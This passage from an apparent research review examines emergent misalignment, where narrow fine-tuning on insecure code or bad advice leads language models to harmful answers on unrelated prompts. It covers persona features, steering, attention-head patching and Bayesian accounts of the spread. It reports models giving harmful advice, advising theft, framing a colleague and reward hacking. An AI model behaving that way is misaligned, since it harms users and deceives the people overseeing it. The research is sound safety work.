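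Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 trained models the original eight questions, to see what this usual measure misses. The rate on those questions tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about individual behaviors. The eight models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Domingues and colleagues also cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who found that rescoring the same answers with a different grader or cutoff changed the rate substantially.

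### What counts as unrelated

The claim that misalignment spreads to unrelated prompts depends on which prompts count as unrelated. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions, ten of which (22.7%) were about health. If a model was trained to give bad health advice, harmful answers to those ten are at least partly the trained behavior. To avoid this problem, EMERGE sorts its test items into 15 subject areas and leaves out those that match the training data.

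Prompts can be similar in ways other than subject, as the results with Python and number formats show. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares prompts by the model's internal activations. It reports that misalignment is more common on test prompts whose activations are closer to those of the training data, a relationship that is almost absent in the models before training. We would expect this from the transfer theorem of Cheng and colleagues, in which the change on a new prompt depends on its overlap with the trained prompts.

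Open-ended prompts could produce the same pattern, because they leave more room for a harmful answer. On three of the paper's datasets, these prompts tended to be closer to the training data. On insecure code, there was no strong relationship between open-endedness and closeness to the training data, so open-endedness alone doesn't explain the result there.

Researchers also use the term "emergent misalignment" for other outcomes, such as fewer refusals in areas a model wasn't trained on. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas. Training on either area could lower refusals in others, and training on safety had the larger effect, for example on requests involving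 bias.

This is a cross-prompt effect, but it is closer to Betley and colleagues' control for compliance than to their main result. A model that refuses less often complies with more harmful requests, whereas the model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that areas with more similar representations in the network's earlier layers were more susceptible to losing refusals.

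## Explanations of the spread from narrow to broad

The transfer theorem of Cheng and colleagues relates the spread to overlap between prompts, but it doesn't explain why a request for code would overlap with a remark about being bored. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues still described the reason for the spread as contested.

One explanation is that the model uses the same internal features to portray a persona on every prompt, so training on bad answers to some prompts strengthens a malicious persona on all of them. Rival explanations are that a broad solution is easier to learn than a narrow one, that the training prompts resemble other prompts, or that training damages the model's ability to keep personas separate.

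### Persona features and steering

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, at every token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector h from a few directions out of a large fixed set:

h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

Here b is a constant vector, each direction d_i is a feature, and a_i measures how active that feature is. For any given token, most of the a_i are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. To test what it does, they steer the model by adding αd_i to h as it generates text. A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it.

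Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on their 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

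The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining. A malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss on the narrow data but also affects answers about everything else. Their reinforcement learning runs offer some support, since o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona after training that rewarded bad answers. They also trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from insecure code on good health advice. This cut its misalignment to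 0.5% within 35 steps, which should not be so easy if the original change were specific to code.

The steering results are causal, but Wang and colleagues chose the ten features because steering with them worked. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) instead chose 126 features in four open models by what they seemed to represent, and 25 of them caused misalignment when strengthened. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 random features that fine-tuning had strengthened. The average best rate was 0.2% or less for the random features and 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

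A feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning causes it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, weakening the feature that had caused the most misalignment did not reliably restore alignment in the fine-tuned models.

Interventions on fine-tuned models are a better test of what training changed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the model's activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Then, while each fine-tuned model generated text, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

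| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, but the effect is causal, and it suggests that different narrow datasets change behavior partly through the same components.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

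All of these features and heads came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Mohammed Nadaf looked for a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training that would misalign it. He had the model read the same answer twice, after a system prompt describing either a reckless or a careful speaker. Because the answer's words were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker described in the prompt.

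Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the average overlap between fields was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. He then fixed a subspace of at most four dimensions, out of 5,120, at each of three layers and intervened on it in several ways.

To remove the subspace, he replaced each activation vector h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In the main experiment, he did this throughout fine-tuning on bad financial advice, then tested the model without the removal. To add the subspace, he pushed the original model's activations along the subspace's leading direction.

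| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Without the intervention | Random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Removed from activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Added to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | about 0% | 0.0% |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% | not tested |
| All else removed from the weight gradient | 11.5% | 26.7% | not tested |

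The 45.4% is for the largest dose at which answers stayed coherent, and the rate rose steadily with the dose.

The result of removing the subspace during training is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. It gave reckless advice in none of its answers to financial questions, down from 90.2%. If the model never learned to give bad financial advice, there was nothing to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that he can't tell whether he removed a misaligned character or the ability to represent characters at all. The random subspace is also a weak control, since it carries far less of the model's normal activity. Adding the subspace to the original model doesn't depend on learning the narrow task, so it is the stronger causal result, though it covers only one model.

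### Where the sharing happens

Removing the subspace from the activations prevented misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient did almost nothing. The tangent kernel helps explain the difference. Let h(x) be the activations at a middle layer on prompt x. For weights before that layer, the chain rule splits the kernel between two prompts into three parts:

K(x',x) = R(x') M(x',x) R(x)ᵀ

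with R(x) = ∂z(x)/∂h(x) and M(x',x) = ( ∂h(x')/∂θ ) ( ∂h(x)/∂θ )ᵀ.

R describes how the later layers turn activations into output scores. M describes how a weight update made for prompt x changes the activations on prompt x'. Removing the subspace from the activations replaces R with R(I − QQᵀ) for both prompts, so no update can affect the output through that subspace.

Filtering the weight gradient is a much weaker restriction. It stops the trained matrices from writing directly into the subspace. But an update at an early layer can write in other directions, and existing intermediate layers can turn that change into a persona shift. M then still moves the activations along the subspace, and the later layers respond as before.

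If this is right, prompts become linked mainly because the later layers use the same persona directions on all of them. Updates can reach those directions through many weights. Two other results from Nadaf support this. In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona directions. When he kept only the part of the gradient that writes into the subspace, misalignment still reached 11.5%, so direct writing is a possible route but not a necessary one.

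The results for activations and weights cannot be compared exactly, because the runs with a filtered gradient trained two types of weight matrix and the others trained seven. Nadaf therefore compares each result with its own control. Removing the subspace after training had only a partial effect, which suggests that a finished model can express misalignment in other ways, unless that intervention was weaker.

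### Tracing the features to pretraining text

Nadaf's model had already been instruction-tuned, so his experiments don't show whether the persona structure came from pretraining or from later training. To look for its source in text, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through their four models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents often involved villains, domination or coercive control. Features related to sarcasm responded to mocking text on many topics.

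This evidence is correlational. A document can activate a feature without having caused the model to learn it, and the documents came from an open collection that only approximates the models' undisclosed training data. Removing such documents before pretraining would test the link directly.

Vetter and colleagues also tested this by fine-tuning models on the documents they had found. They paired human-written documents with suitable user prompts and cleaned up the formatting. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0% at the same learning rate, so the content of the documents mattered as well as the format.

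The human-written text may have failed because it didn't read like an assistant's answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did find broad misalignment after fine-tuning models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange site. Even the highest-rated answers caused some, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing earlier safety training, which any fine-tuning can erode.

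### Whether training can find a narrow solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without changing its other behavior. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training favors the broad solution because it is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other questions. A large difference in alignment within such a pair would suggest a narrower solution.

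With 24 test questions, the largest difference was about 17 points out of 100. With 320 questions about harmful topics, it shrank to about 2 points, so the differences in the small test were probably noise. Overall, models that learned the bad advice better became more misaligned.

This shows that ordinary training didn't find a narrow solution, but one may still exist. The two-number network had a solution that fitted prompt A and left prompt B unchanged, yet training on A alone didn't reach it. No learning-rate schedule would have helped, because a schedule changes the size of the steps but doesn't determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

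Zhang and colleagues also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning, using only the original model's activations on the test questions. Some of this correlation may arise because some questions tend to produce harmful answers from any model. In a second measurement, closer to the transfer theorem, they compared the original model's activations on training and test prompts. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during training. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions.

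### Similarity without a persona

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a persona may be unnecessary to explain the spread, because similarity between prompts predicts it so well. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data (rank correlation −0.73). They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which roughly halved the misalignment rate on average. Because they changed the format directly, this second result shows a causal effect, which the correlation with distance does not.

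Their strongest objection to a single shared persona is that the directions separating misaligned from aligned answers in activation space can differ between training sets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical and insecure-code training had one of −0.04. In the model trained on medical data, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

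These results rule out a single universal direction of misalignment, but not several persona features that different data activate in different proportions. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code misbehaved differently from models trained on bad advice and activated a different mix of features.

Li and colleagues also argue that if fine-tuning switched a model to a general evil persona, its harmfulness should not depend on a prompt's distance from the training data. When they told four models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, it was as strong as after fine-tuning. The results would also fit a persona that fine-tuning activates more strongly on prompts closer to the training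 data.

### Damage to the ability to keep personas apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning on harmful data blurs the model's representations of different characters. They tested four models before and after training on secure or insecure code. Each model answered a 30-item questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 characters, answering each question ten times per character.

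After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% before. Its answers also became less stable. Its repeated ratings differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge, so the change wasn't simply a loss of ability.

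However, much of the effect isn't specific to harmful data. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Across the four models, the measure of how consistently a character answered fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

Costa and Vicente looked for the same change inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded activations for 1,000 characters and computed the participation ratio,

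PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n directions. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a point. A shift of every character by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged, so persona representations changed in some other way too. But the comparison is correlational and rests on one training run for each kind of code.

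Misalignment is easy to reverse, which is some evidence against extensive damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single feature associated with the assistant's role and reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models (2026)* also reports that character changed coherently while general abilities remained intact. Costa and Vicente point out that damage and a change in character may occur together.

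### Where the predictions differ

If the model infers a malicious author from bad answers, training on the same insecure code should cause more misalignment when the assistant hides the flaw than when a user asks for it. If the spread is only a by-product of changing the weights, the effect should be about the same in both cases.

Nadaf compared training on hidden flaws with training on requested ones by measuring the cosine between the first training step and the gradient that favors misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The cosine was 0.0194 for hidden flaws and 0.0179 for requested ones, a small but consistent difference. Training on ordinary helpful chat gave 0.0235, however, so most of this push toward misaligned answers had nothing to do with bad intent. After full training, the models trained on hidden flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on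 requested flaws 4.5 to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-4o, though Nadaf's measurement is crude at such low rates.

A cleaner test of the persona subspace would remove it while the model learns insecure code, then check the code with an automatic tool, so that the measure of the narrow task no longer depends on how aligned the answers sound. If the model still learned to write flawed code but gave no misaligned answers elsewhere, the spread would depend on the subspace. If the model also failed to learn to write flawed code, the original result would do little to explain why misalignment spreads.

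Costa and Vicente propose testing their own hypothesis by training on harmful data while also training the model to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If misalignment persisted while the characters stayed distinct, that would favor a shift toward a malicious persona as the explanation. If misalignment disappeared, that would fit collapse, but the added training might also have blocked the shift, so researchers would need to measure the toxic persona feature in the same run.

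## Whether cross-prompt effects refute the Bayesian account

Changes that spread from one prompt to another suggest a short argument against the per-prompt account:

1. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the account predicts that training leaves the model's answers to that prompt unchanged.
2. Training does change the answers to such prompts.
3. Therefore the account does not describe trained networks.

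The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only under conditions that many experiments do not meet.

### Conditions on the premises

The exact optimum supports the first premise only for trained prompts, and only if β is positive. Extending the premise to untrained prompts requires another assumption. The original insecure-code experiment cannot contradict the formula for the optimum, because it used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

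Many training runs also lack the KL penalty that the formula requires. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, note that developers can keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty, for example by stopping once the KL divergence reaches a limit. They do not think the proof of convergence to a Bayesian posterior covers this case, though they suspect the difference matters little in practice.

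A commenter on their post suggested that the penalties used in practice are so weak that training resembles a Bayesian update on data in which every example appears 50 times. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.02 counts the same evidence 50 times, so the result is still a posterior but an extremely confident one.

The experiments that support the second premise meet these conditions to different degrees.

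| Changed behavior | Training | KL penalty | Where the change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | reinforcement learning | not stated | other system prompts |
| Advice to steal, o3-mini | reinforcement learning on insecure code | not stated | untrained prompts |
| Framing a colleague, Olmo 7B | reinforcement learning on coding tests | β = 0.02 | untrained prompts |
| Harmful advice, GPT-4o | supervised, on insecure code | none | untrained prompts |

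The Olmo run comes closest, because its penalty is known and its grader runs coding tests, which neither reward nor penalize framing colleagues. But none of these experiments measured a trained prompt with equal rewards and a known penalty. On such a prompt, the penalty pulls the answers back toward the reference policy, and the change might well disappear.

The argument therefore refutes the claim that a trained model follows the tilted posterior on prompts that were not used in training. It does not affect the theorem about prompts that were used in training, or rule out other Bayesian descriptions of the model.

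### One posterior for all prompts

The strongest reply applies Bayes' rule to a hidden variable z that all prompts share, such as the character of the assistant. After training, the probability of answer y to a new prompt x' is

p(y|x') = Σ_z p(z|data) p(y|x',z)

If the training examples are independent given z, then

p(z|data) ∝ p(z) Π_i p(y_i|x_i,z)

Training changes how much weight each character has, and the answers to every prompt depend on those weights, so the answers to x' can change even without any reward on x'.

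Suppose a malicious character has a prior probability of 1% and is 20 times as likely as an ordinary assistant to produce an undisclosed security flaw. The malicious character also gives harmful answers to an unrelated question half the time, while the ordinary assistant never does.

| Undisclosed flaws in the data | Odds of the malicious character | Probability | Harmful answers to the unrelated question |
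|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 400 to 99 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 99% | 49% |

If the user asks for the flaw to teach a security class, an ordinary assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability of the malicious character stays at 1% however many examples the data contains. This explains the security-class control more directly than similarity between prompts does, because both datasets contain the same code.

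However, the original reason for the Bayesian reading does not support this reply. The tilted posterior maximizes the training objective, but the shared posterior generally does not. Suppose the unrelated question is in the training data and all its answers earn the same reward. Raising the share of harmful answers to that question from 0.5% to 40% gains no reward and incurs a penalty of about 1.45β. The shared posterior is therefore a hypothesis about how networks generalize, and it needs separate evidence.

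### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward fitted to human judgments. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) put forward the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which says that RLHF produces a model that is still predictive rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. The model now implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, according to the hypothesis. They called it "plausible, but uncertain".

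They described two ways it could fail. First, a pretrained model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the right conditional might be more complex to encode than a simple goal that happens to produce high-reward answers. They thought a KL penalty, or mixing in more pretraining, could reduce the first risk by making the model keep its general ability to predict text.

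The hypothesis does not specify what the model conditions on, and cross-prompt effects depend on exactly that. Korbak and colleagues' formula reweights whole texts. Splitting a text into a prompt x and an answer y gives

π_ref(x,y) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ_y' π_ref(x,y') exp(r(x,y')/β) = π*(y|x)

The probability of the prompt cancels, leaving the tilted posterior. Treating fine-tuning as conditioning in this sense therefore supports only the per-prompt account. A model may infer from a piece of code that its author is malicious, but that inference is about the author of one text, and the next may have a different author.

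A change can spread across prompts only if the training data carries information about something that many texts share. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictive model that allows this. The model represents hidden states of the world and infers them from the text it observes, and supervised fine-tuning supplies more evidence than a prompt can hold. Their description supports a posterior shared across prompts.

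Hubinger and colleagues also suggest, however, that a KL penalty would ensure that the hypothesis is true if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice. That result covers only the reweighting of individual texts, so we can't use it to determine which hidden state the model infers. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar problem: a reward for helpfulness fits both "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful". The two could give the same answers to every training prompt but different answers elsewhere.

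### Personas as hypotheses

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) states the shared version of the Bayesian account. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the "Assistant" whose turns it writes. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's answer and lowers the weight of the others. Since the same Assistant appears in every conversation, an answer about code is also evidence about how the Assistant would answer a question about money.

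The hidden variable could be something other than malice. *The persona selection model* describes a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The same paper lists malice, subversion and sarcasm as possible explanations of insecure code. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes another variable, a missing filter on what the model writes.

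With this much freedom, a researcher can choose a z to fit almost any result after seeing it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

Zhao and colleagues measured personas before fine-tuning, so they did not choose the variable after seeing the results. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits stayed more confined to the training prompt when that prompt produced activations further from the default assistant's. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

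Habits that spread widely also depended more on activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. This fits a shared Assistant variable, but it also fits gradient-based transfer, which should spread habits more between prompts with similar activations.

### Six thousand examples and a 20% rate

Two examples are enough in the worked case, but Betley and colleagues used 6,000. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each one would leave practically no doubt that the character is malicious. Yet *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

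One explanation is that training converged on a malicious character who behaves badly only some of the time. The 20% would then be the rate at which that character behaves badly, p(y|x',z), and more data of the same kind would not change it.

Another possible explanation is that the examples are so similar that each one after the first adds little evidence. If the malicious character always misbehaved, a 20% misbehavior rate would require final odds of 1 to 4, about 25 times the starting odds. A single example multiplies the odds by 20, so all 6,000 would count as about 1.07 independent examples. A discount this steep could fit almost any rate, so it explains little unless researchers can estimate it separately.

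Competition between characters could also produce a stable intermediate rate. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good but...* considers an evil AI and a "good-but-reward-hacking" AI, which cheats on flawed tasks but otherwise behaves well. Both would cheat on such tasks, so training data full of cheating makes both more probable relative to a wholly good AI but does not change the ratio of their probabilities. The post argues that the evil AI ends up more probable because it is much more common in pretraining text.

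By the same reasoning, a 20% rate could mean that a narrowly flawed character started out four times as likely as a malicious one. But the ratio would stay close to that after 6,000 examples only if the two characters predicted them almost equally well. If the malicious character gave each answer 1.001 times the probability that the flawed one did, the odds would shift 400-fold in its favor.

If personas compete this way, changing the prior should change the outcome. In a comment on the post, a researcher reported that adding text about well-behaved AIs to pretraining had not reduced emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice. This is weak evidence against a shared posterior, because even a hundredfold increase in the prior odds of a good character would not outweigh two examples that each favor a bad one by 20 to 1.

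Conversations with several questions could help distinguish some of these explanations. If the posterior is still divided between characters, one harmful answer is further evidence of malice, so the next answer should be harmful much more than 20% of the time. The rate should stay near 20% if training has instead concentrated the posterior on one character who misbehaves occasionally.

How quickly misalignment disappears is a problem for all three explanations. Wang and colleagues reversed most of it in GPT-4o with 35 steps of training on good health advice. An exact posterior gives old and new examples the same weight, so if good and bad answers were equally strong evidence, offsetting 6,000 flawed answers in 35 steps would take about 170 good ones per step. Unless the batches were that large, recent examples probably counted for more, as they often do in gradient training.

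### The same inference without changing any weights

If training examples work as evidence about a character, they should also have some effect when they appear in the prompt. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt, written as questions and answers (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With more facts, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions also fell, from about 92 to about 53 out of 100.

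They propose that fine-tuning and context contribute to the same total:

log-odds of a persona = prior + change from fine-tuning + change from context

Berczi and colleagues tested whether context could undo fine-tuning by training GPT-4.1 on such facts and then filling its prompt with ordinary AI-assistant answers. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had trained for two epochs but only 14% after five, a change they describe as the persona crystallizing.

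Adding log-odds predicts roughly this pattern. The model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time after two epochs and 99% after five. Subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds lowers those rates to 17% and 89%, reductions of about three quarters and one tenth. The comparison is loose because the measured recovery was in alignment, not in claimed identity.

Other data fits the Bayesian account less well. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names can shift a model's apparent era, but putting even up to 90 examples in context had practically no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that bird names don't point to a persona well represented in pretraining, but that doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same data works.

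Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, presented the same eight harmful answers to a Gemini model in different ways. When the answers were presented as documents, misalignment on a broad set of questions was below 1%. Presenting them as examples of the assistant's own answers raised it by 30 to 32 percentage points. A posterior over the assistant's character predicts this difference, because bad advice from someone else is not evidence about the assistant. This account also fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that human-written villain texts misaligned models less reliably than questions and answers based on those texts.

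But when Liu and colleagues presented the harmful answers as a log of an assistant's responses, the rate was only 3.9%, although the log seems to be just as informative about the assistant's character. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3% for the log and from 0% to 68.0% for documents. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the model following a cue to continue a pattern. Several other models showed no difference between examples and documents.

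### Departing from the target and inventing behavior

A model departs from the tilted posterior whenever its answer probabilities for a prompt x differ from π*(·|x). Its behavior is new if it gives answers that the reference policy would practically never give. The two are easy to confuse when a behavior's rate in a test rises from 0% to 20%.

When all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the exact tilted posterior is the same as the original model's distribution, so even a rise in goblin mentions from 0.01% to 0.04% is a departure from it. But the original model already mentioned goblins sometimes, so the rise doesn't require answers that the original model couldn't produce.

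Departures from the tilted posterior can also remove behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of mode collapse, in which a model comes to answer in one high-reward way and rarely in others that earn equal reward. The tilted posterior would keep the relative probabilities these answers had before RL.

A shared posterior permits departures but puts a limit on invention:

p_after(y|x') ≤ p_before(y|x') × max_z [ p(z|data) / p(z) ]

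This holds because training only reweights the same characters, so no answer's probability can grow by a larger factor than the weight of the character that grew most. A character that starts with 1% of the weight can grow at most 100-fold, so it can make any answer at most 100 times more likely. If 20% of answers are harmful after training, at least 0.2% were harmful before.

Small tests can't rule this out. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. With a true rate of 0.2%, that would happen 45% of the time. A more precise estimate is possible with answers from the trained model. For a class of answers G,

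π_ref(G|x') = E_{y∼π(·|x')} [ 1_G(y) π_ref(y|x') / π(y|x') ]

where 1_G(y) is 1 if y is in G and 0 otherwise. The trained model produces harmful answers often, so there are plenty to score under both models. The estimate can be noisy, because the ratio varies greatly between long answers. If it came out at one in a trillion, no character with a prior of 1% could explain the change.

A softmax network gives every answer some probability, so whether training has invented an answer is always a matter of degree. *The persona selection model* allows that training does more than reweight existing personas, since models also learn new capabilities, such as a developer's syntax for calling tools.

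### Predictions that separate the accounts

A shared posterior and plain gradient generalization both predict that narrow training can have broad effects, but they predict different results when researchers vary something other than the evidence. The comparison below assumes that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of characters.

| Experiment | Shared posterior | Gradient generalization |
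|---|---|---|
| Train different layers on the same data | same spread to other prompts | spread can differ |
| Tell the model which character to play | that character answers as before | its answers can change |
| Reverse the order of two training stages | same final behavior | final behavior can differ |
| Include penalized prompts with equal rewards | their answers change along with the rest | their answers return to the reference, if the network has the capacity |

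The choice of layers matters for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only three consecutive layers at a time and compared the rates of unsafe advice inside and outside the training field. For Olmo-3-7B trained on medical advice and tested on sports, the slope relating the two rates on the probit scale was 1.15 for the earliest layers and 0.69 for the last ones. Averaged across models, training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of fields. The choice hardly mattered for flattery.

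The number of trainable weights may matter too. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, varied the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added weight matrices, from 2 to 512 and found that misalignment peaked at around rank 50. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rank barely changed the slope, so rank may affect how much a model learns more than how far the learned behavior spreads. A defender of the shared posterior can call these differences errors in approximate inference, but that explanation then depends on the network's architecture.

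There is mixed evidence on whether characters stay fixed. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. To separate changes in the prior from changes in knowledge of each source, they fitted this formula to the probability of the next example after n examples in context:

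[ P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋ ] / [ P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋ ]

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the correct source and the other sources, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities those sources give to an example, and K measures how much evidence each example supplies. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, but more fine-tuning also changed the models' knowledge of the other sources.

After instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior on harmful behavior, but examples could bring the behavior back just as easily as before. These conclusions depend on the formula, which fitted the fine-tuned small models about as well as a simple logistic curve did.

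Costa and Vicente's role-playing test is a more direct check because its prompts specified the character. GPT-4o's answers in those roles still changed after training on insecure or secure code. But specifying a character may not fix z completely. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, while the original model accepted none.

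The results on layers and role-play count against an exact posterior over fixed characters, but a looser version of the Bayesian account still fits much of the evidence. Networks may represent a few character-like variables that affect many prompts, and training may shift the log-odds of those variables roughly as evidence would. That would explain why the apparent intention behind an answer matters. The size of the shift would still depend on the optimizer and the trained weights, which Bayes' rule doesn't include.

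Nadaf tested another prediction, that bad examples from several fields should be better evidence of a general character than the same amount from one field. With the amount of training text fixed, training on four fields together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers 12.6 nats more than training on each field separately and adding the weight changes. But it also raised the log-probability of aligned answers, and the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers was 9.2 nats higher with the added weight changes. Judged misalignment was 26.9% with four fields and averaged 15.4% with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

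Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit first without a system prompt and then under a specific one. A cleaner test would be to reverse the two stages, keeping the number of steps and the learning rates the same, and see whether the final rate of the habit depends only on the data, as it must for a posterior.

Training on prompts with equal rewards would also test the original argument. Researchers could reward insecure code on coding prompts, include unrelated questions on which every answer earns the same reward, and apply a known KL penalty to both. If the answers to the unrelated questions changed and stayed changed after long training, the per-prompt account would fail on the trained prompts where its prediction is strongest. Either a shared posterior or an amortization gap could explain that result, so they would also need to check whether a larger network removed the change.

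## What keeps a trained change confined to its own prompts

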